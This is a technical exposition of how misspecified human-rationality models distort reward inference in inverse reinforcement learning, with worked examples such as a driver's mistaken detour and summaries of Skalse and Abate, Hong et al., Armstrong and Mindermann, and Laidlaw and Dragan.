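The entropy-regularised model allows for random errors, but people's errors are often systematic. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. If the commuter's only goal is already known to be a short journey, the model still predicts the shortest route with high confidence on the fifth day.

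A learner that doesn't know the reward would instead wrongly infer a preference from the repeated error, as with the driver who avoided a bridge because of a false belief about its tolls.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared two ways of inferring rewards from biased simulated experts, using random MDPs and a car simulation. One used the correct model of the bias, and the other assumed that the expert was Boltzmann-rational. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one gridworld, a short-sighted expert headed for the only reward within its four-step horizon. The learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred that this reward was nearly as good as a better one further away.

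### A detour that looks like a preference

Suppose a driver passes ten junctions, each with a short road and a longer one. At nine of them, the driver takes the short road 90% of the time. At the tenth, the driver wrongly believes the short road is closed and always takes the longer one. The learner records ten choices at each junction but has no information about the false belief.

Let δ be the reward of the short road minus that of the long one. With λ = 1, the driver's true δ is log 9, or 2.2, at every junction. Suppose the features are a road's length and a yes-or-no feature for each junction. GPIRL's kernel then gives the ten values of δ the same variance, here 4, and the same correlation between any two junctions. The MAP estimates predict:

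| Correlation between junctions | Short road at the other nine | Short road at the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 81% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 16% |
| 0 | 86% | 7% |

With a correlation of 1, the reward depends only on length, so the first row is a linear reward with one feature and cannot represent a preference for one particular detour. The learner therefore treats the ten detours as noise and lowers its estimate of δ to 1.4. A robot that plans with this reward takes the short road everywhere, as the driver would want. With a correlation of 0, the learner infers that the detour is worth 2.6 more than the short road, so the robot takes the detour on every trip, even though the short road was never closed.

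The flexible GP does worse here, but a linear reward can also do worse than a GP. If the learner had records from the tenth junction only, the linear reward would imply a general preference for long roads and predict the short road only 7% of the time at the other nine. A GP with a correlation of 0 would predict 50% there. A linear reward spreads an error over every state that shares the feature, which makes the error smaller if most of the data are sound but otherwise makes predictions worse in those other states too. The linear reward would also learn the false preference, as the GP does, if one of its features, such as "passes the park", applied only to the detour.

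Smoothness helps if the expert behaves correctly in most similar situations, as in the second row. But it is only a prior, and more data can override it. With 100 choices at each junction instead of ten, the 76% in that row falls to 44%. GPIRL also learns its relevance weights from the same demonstrations. These are about 60 million times as probable under the rewards in the last row as under those in the first, which strongly favours weights that treat the tenth junction as special. If the driver holds a false belief about main roads in general, smoothness extends the error to main roads the driver has never used.

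### Which mismatches are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches leave the inferred reward usable. They treat an expert model as a function from rewards to policies. The learner assumes the model f, but the expert follows g. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward Rₕ for which f(Rₕ) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if

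- f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent,
- f(R₁) = f(R₂) also implies that they are equivalent,
- f can produce every policy that g produces, and
- f and g are different.

Skalse and Abate use two definitions of "equivalent". Under the weaker one, two rewards have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they rank all policies in the same order. The table lists the experts to which each model is robust:

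| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any expert who sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often | Only Boltzmann-rational experts with another rationality coefficient |
| Entropy-regularised | Only experts who act like an entropy-regularised expert with some reward that has the same optimal policies | Only entropy-regularised experts with another temperature |

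A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats the expert's most frequent action in each state as the best one. The exact shape of the expert's noise therefore doesn't affect which policies the learner infers to be optimal.

The entropy-regularised model is less tolerant, because the most frequent action in this model need not be the best. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses between a road to one town and a road that forks towards two others, each worth 0.5 more than the first. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the expert takes the forking road 62% of the time. A learner that assumes an entropy-regularised expert attributes log 2, or 0.69, of the forking road's value to having a choice at the fork. It therefore infers that the two towns are each worth 0.19 less than the first, and its optimal policy wrongly takes the road to the first town.

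The driver with the false belief fits nowhere in the table, because at the tenth junction the driver always takes the worse road.

A wrong temperature only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bounds how far the expert's policy falls short of the one the learner would expect. If the expert's inverse temperature is ηᴱ and the learner assumes η, the shortfall is at most (ηᴱ/η − 1)² times a constant that depends on the reward and the environment.

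### How wrong the reward can become

These results only classify two rewards as equivalent or not, so they don't distinguish a small error from a severe one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measure the distance between rewards. Euclidean distance would be misleading, because multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far without changing how it ranks policies, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 at the charger are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

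Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance instead. Some changes to a reward never affect how policies compare, such as adding v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′). Of the versions of each reward that differ only by such changes, they take the one with the smallest sum of squares and scale it to length 1. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two results. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, although by their formula the angle is 60 degrees and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A small distance limits how much true reward a robot can lose by switching to a policy that the learned reward ranks higher.

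Researchers proved that the entropy-regularised model keeps the error within ε if and only if the real expert acts exactly like an entropy-regularised expert whose reward is within ε of the true one. This condition is hard to check for a real person, so they also studied three specific mismatches.

Suppose the expert's policy is always within some small distance of the one the model predicts. Then for any ε < 1, no continuous expert model can guarantee an error below ε, however small that distance is. For example, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the corridor robot in cell 2 goes right 50.4% of the time if the charger is worth 0.01, and 49.6% of the time if it is worth −0.01. Opposite rewards therefore produce almost identical policies. Requiring larger rewards doesn't help, because adding 1 to the reward of every cell leaves both policies unchanged.

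How much this result matters in practice depends on the expert. A learner would need about 15,000 choices in cell 2 to tell these two robots apart, even with a perfect model. The example concerns experts who are nearly indifferent between their options, so we can infer little from it about a driver who takes the short road 90% of the time.

If the learner's discount factor is wrong at all, none of the three standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5, except in environments where actions make no difference. Skalse and Abate explain this with a three-state example. A driver can go from A to C either directly or through B. One reward function gives 0.5 for the direct road and 0 for everything else. A second adds 90 for going from A to B and −100 for going from B to C. At γ = 0.9 these additions cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the direct road is better by 0.5 under both rewards. At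 γ = 0.89 they leave a gain of 1, so a driver with the second reward prefers to go through B. A learner that observes this driver and assumes γ = 0.9 will conclude that the route through B is better, although at 0.9 the direct road is better under the true reward.

This example needs large rewards that depend on the action and almost cancel. GPIRL excludes it because its rewards depend only on the state, and the error can then be mild. Suppose the corridor robot has a discount factor of 0.9 and the learner uses 0.89. The state-only reward that reproduces the robot's behaviour is then 0, 0.01 and 1.02 in the three cells, up to a constant, instead of 0, 0 and 1. If the learner uses 0.8, the reward is 0, 0.10 and 1.24. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid their negative results if the restricted set still contains the true reward.

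The same limit of 0.5 applies if the learner has any transition probability wrong. Suppose pressing "right" on a slippery grid moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any move with a rightward part and −1 for any with a leftward part. Another gives −1 for a straight move right, 2 for each rightward diagonal, and the opposite amounts for moves to the left. On this grid, both rewards average 1 for pressing "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" or "down", so the expert behaves the same way under either. On a grid without slipping, the two rewards are opposites. This example also falls outside GPIRL, because GPIRL's reward cannot depend on which cell a move leads to.

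### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They consider a reward with parameters θ that the learner fits by maximum likelihood. They assume that exactly one θ fits the expert best, and that the log-probability of every action curves downwards in θ at a rate of at least some c > 0. This second condition is strong log-concavity. Then

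E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × D

where θ* are the true parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's policy and the policy the model predicts for θ*, over the states the expert visits.

This is easy to see when the data are unlimited, because the learner then chooses θ̃, the θ that minimises the divergence between the expert's policy and the model's. The divergence has curvature of at least c, so if θ* is a distance d from θ̃, the divergence is at least ½cd² higher at θ* than at θ̃. It is D at θ* and at least 0 at θ̃, so ½cd² is at most D.

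For a single choice between two options whose rewards differ by θ, with θ between −3 and 3, the curvature is lowest at the ends of the range, so c = 0.045. An expert with θ* = 1 and a temperature of 0.8 acts as if θ were 1.25, so a learner that assumes a temperature of 1 makes a squared error of 0.06, which is below the bound of 0.25. Without a limit on θ, the curvature could approach zero and there would be no bound.

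Hong and colleagues also bounded D for two biases. With |A| actions and rewards of at most R, an expert whose discount factor is γ* instead of the assumed γ has

D ≤ 2|A|R |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

The bound shrinks in proportion to the mismatch, but the constant is large. With five actions, R = 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound allows a divergence of 9.1. A model that gave all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most log 5, or about 1.6.

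Hong and colleagues' experiments gave better results than these constants suggest. On gridworlds, simulated experts were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. In a lunar landing game, other simulated experts misjudged the lander's response or were still learning to fly. In each case, the reward error grew steadily with the divergence. The researchers then recorded ten people playing the game. These players tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. The inferred reward improved as the researchers moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards a policy that imitated the players. But each experiment inferred a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which leaves much less room for false preferences than a GP with 64 free rewards.

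Skalse and Abate object to both conditions and to the measure of error. The uniqueness condition usually fails because more than one reward fits the data best. They call strong log-concavity opaque and criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving open whether it normally holds. They also object to measuring error by the difference in parameters, because even a small difference can reverse the ranking of policies.

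Hong and colleagues give a 3 by 3 grid that violates log-concavity, where going up is optimal for low and high values of the parameter but not for values in between. GPIRL also violates it, since the posterior in the earlier example of a road that forks towards two towns had two equally high peaks, which strong log-concavity rules out. Their theorem is therefore a reason to improve expert models, but its guarantee does not apply to GPIRL.

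### Reward or irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate an expert's reward from its irrationality, which limits the natural response of inferring both. They represent an expert as a reward and a planner, which turns rewards into policies and contains all the expert's biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, since a planner can ignore the reward altogether. Observing the expert in more environments does not necessarily resolve the ambiguity.

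Scientists often choose among explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and describe three degenerate pairs that all fit the observed policy:

- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does
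- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the expert does

A short program can build each degenerate planner-reward pair from the policy. Any pair that fits must produce the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. In any reasonable programming language, the degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to a program's length, so favouring simpler pairs does not even separate what people want from the exact opposite.

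Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. They support this conjecture with qualitative arguments. They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation cannot supply.

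GPIRL avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. The entropy-regularised model prevents the learner from inferring that the driver is trying to get lost. But this model is a normative assumption, and the data can only partly test it. State-only rewards cannot explain every policy, so a misfit is possible, but it would not show whether the fault lies in the planner, the features or the restriction on rewards. The detour would not produce a misfit, because a reward for the detour fits the driver's choices well.

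### How people depart from the model

The GPIRL test with human drivers scored the resulting policies, so it did not measure how well the model predicted individual choices. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, with 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their baseline was adversarial IRL, a neural-network method that assumes an entropy-regularised expert who considers all future rewards.

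Earlier experiments, which they review, suggest that people look only a limited number of steps ahead. Time pressure shortens this horizon, and the prospect of a large loss can make people stop exploring a plan. The researchers therefore trained several policies on one shared reward, each adding up rewards explicitly over a different number of steps and estimating the rest. A second model chose how to mix these policies in each state. On held-out episodes, the most probable action matched the participant's more often:

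| Task | Full-horizon model | State-dependent foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a road | 54.9% | 64.7% |
| Overtaking | 62.9% | 71.8% |

A mixture of several policies is more flexible than a single one, so part of the gain may come from that flexibility rather than from modelling foresight. But the inferred horizons correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity, which suggests that they reflect real differences between people. The shared reward was consistent with the reward inferred by the full-horizon model, so in these tasks, assuming the wrong planner seems to have harmed predictions of behaviour more than it harmed the inferred reward.

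Laidlaw and Dragan tested how well models predict the actions of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They gave the models the true reward, so any failure came from the assumptions about how people choose actions. In some kitchens, the model that assumes independent errors predicted people's actions no better than random guessing.

### Proposed repairs

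The simplest repair is to fit the temperature or let it vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single rationality coefficient with a function of the state. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) infers one reward from two sets of demonstrations, but gives each set its own rationality parameter because people attend to different features in each. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the coefficient when learning from people's comparisons of AI outputs, so that less reliable comparisons get less weight.

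This helps if an expert is more erratic in some situations than in others, but it cannot explain the detour. Even a driver who chose at random at the tenth junction would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking the detour ten times in a row. If the driver had the false preference for the detour, the chance would be about one half. The ten choices therefore favour the false preference over random choice by about 500 to one, unless the learner has another reason to treat choices at that junction as unreliable.

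A learner can also model the bias explicitly. Suppose it starts with a 5% probability that the driver believes the tenth road is closed. After ten detours, this probability, averaged over the possible rewards, rises to 31% if the junctions are uncorrelated, because it is still plausible that the driver likes the detour. Under the smooth prior that failed on its own, with a correlation of 0.9, it rises above 99%, because the driver's choices elsewhere make such a liking very improbable.

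The difficulty is knowing which bias to include. Skalse and Abate list methods for experts who discount the future hyperbolically or are sensitive to risk, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases in what people pay attention to. Most of these methods assume that the person's policy stays fixed, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out. The learner in that paper observes someone who is still finding out what they like. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the link between behaviour and reward from examples instead of assuming it, but it needs examples from people who behave the same way as the person whose reward it will infer.

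Laidlaw and Dragan propose a more general repair, which doesn't require the designer to name the bias. They assume that a person chooses a whole policy at once, with probability

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. A person who has taken the detour before is then likely to take it again. To see the effect on reward inference, suppose the driver has only two possible habits at the tenth junction, always the short road or always the detour, and let J be the return from a single trip. With β = 1 and the true δ of 2.2, the driver has a 10% chance of forming the detour habit, and all ten detours follow from it. With independent errors, their probability would be one in ten billion. The evidence for a false preference falls from about five billion to one to about nine to one, which a smooth prior could outweigh.

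The full distribution covers every possible policy, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network. In Overcooked, this approximation predicted people's actions about as well as a model trained by imitation on far more human data. They expect it would also improve reward inference, but their experiments used a known reward and did not test this.
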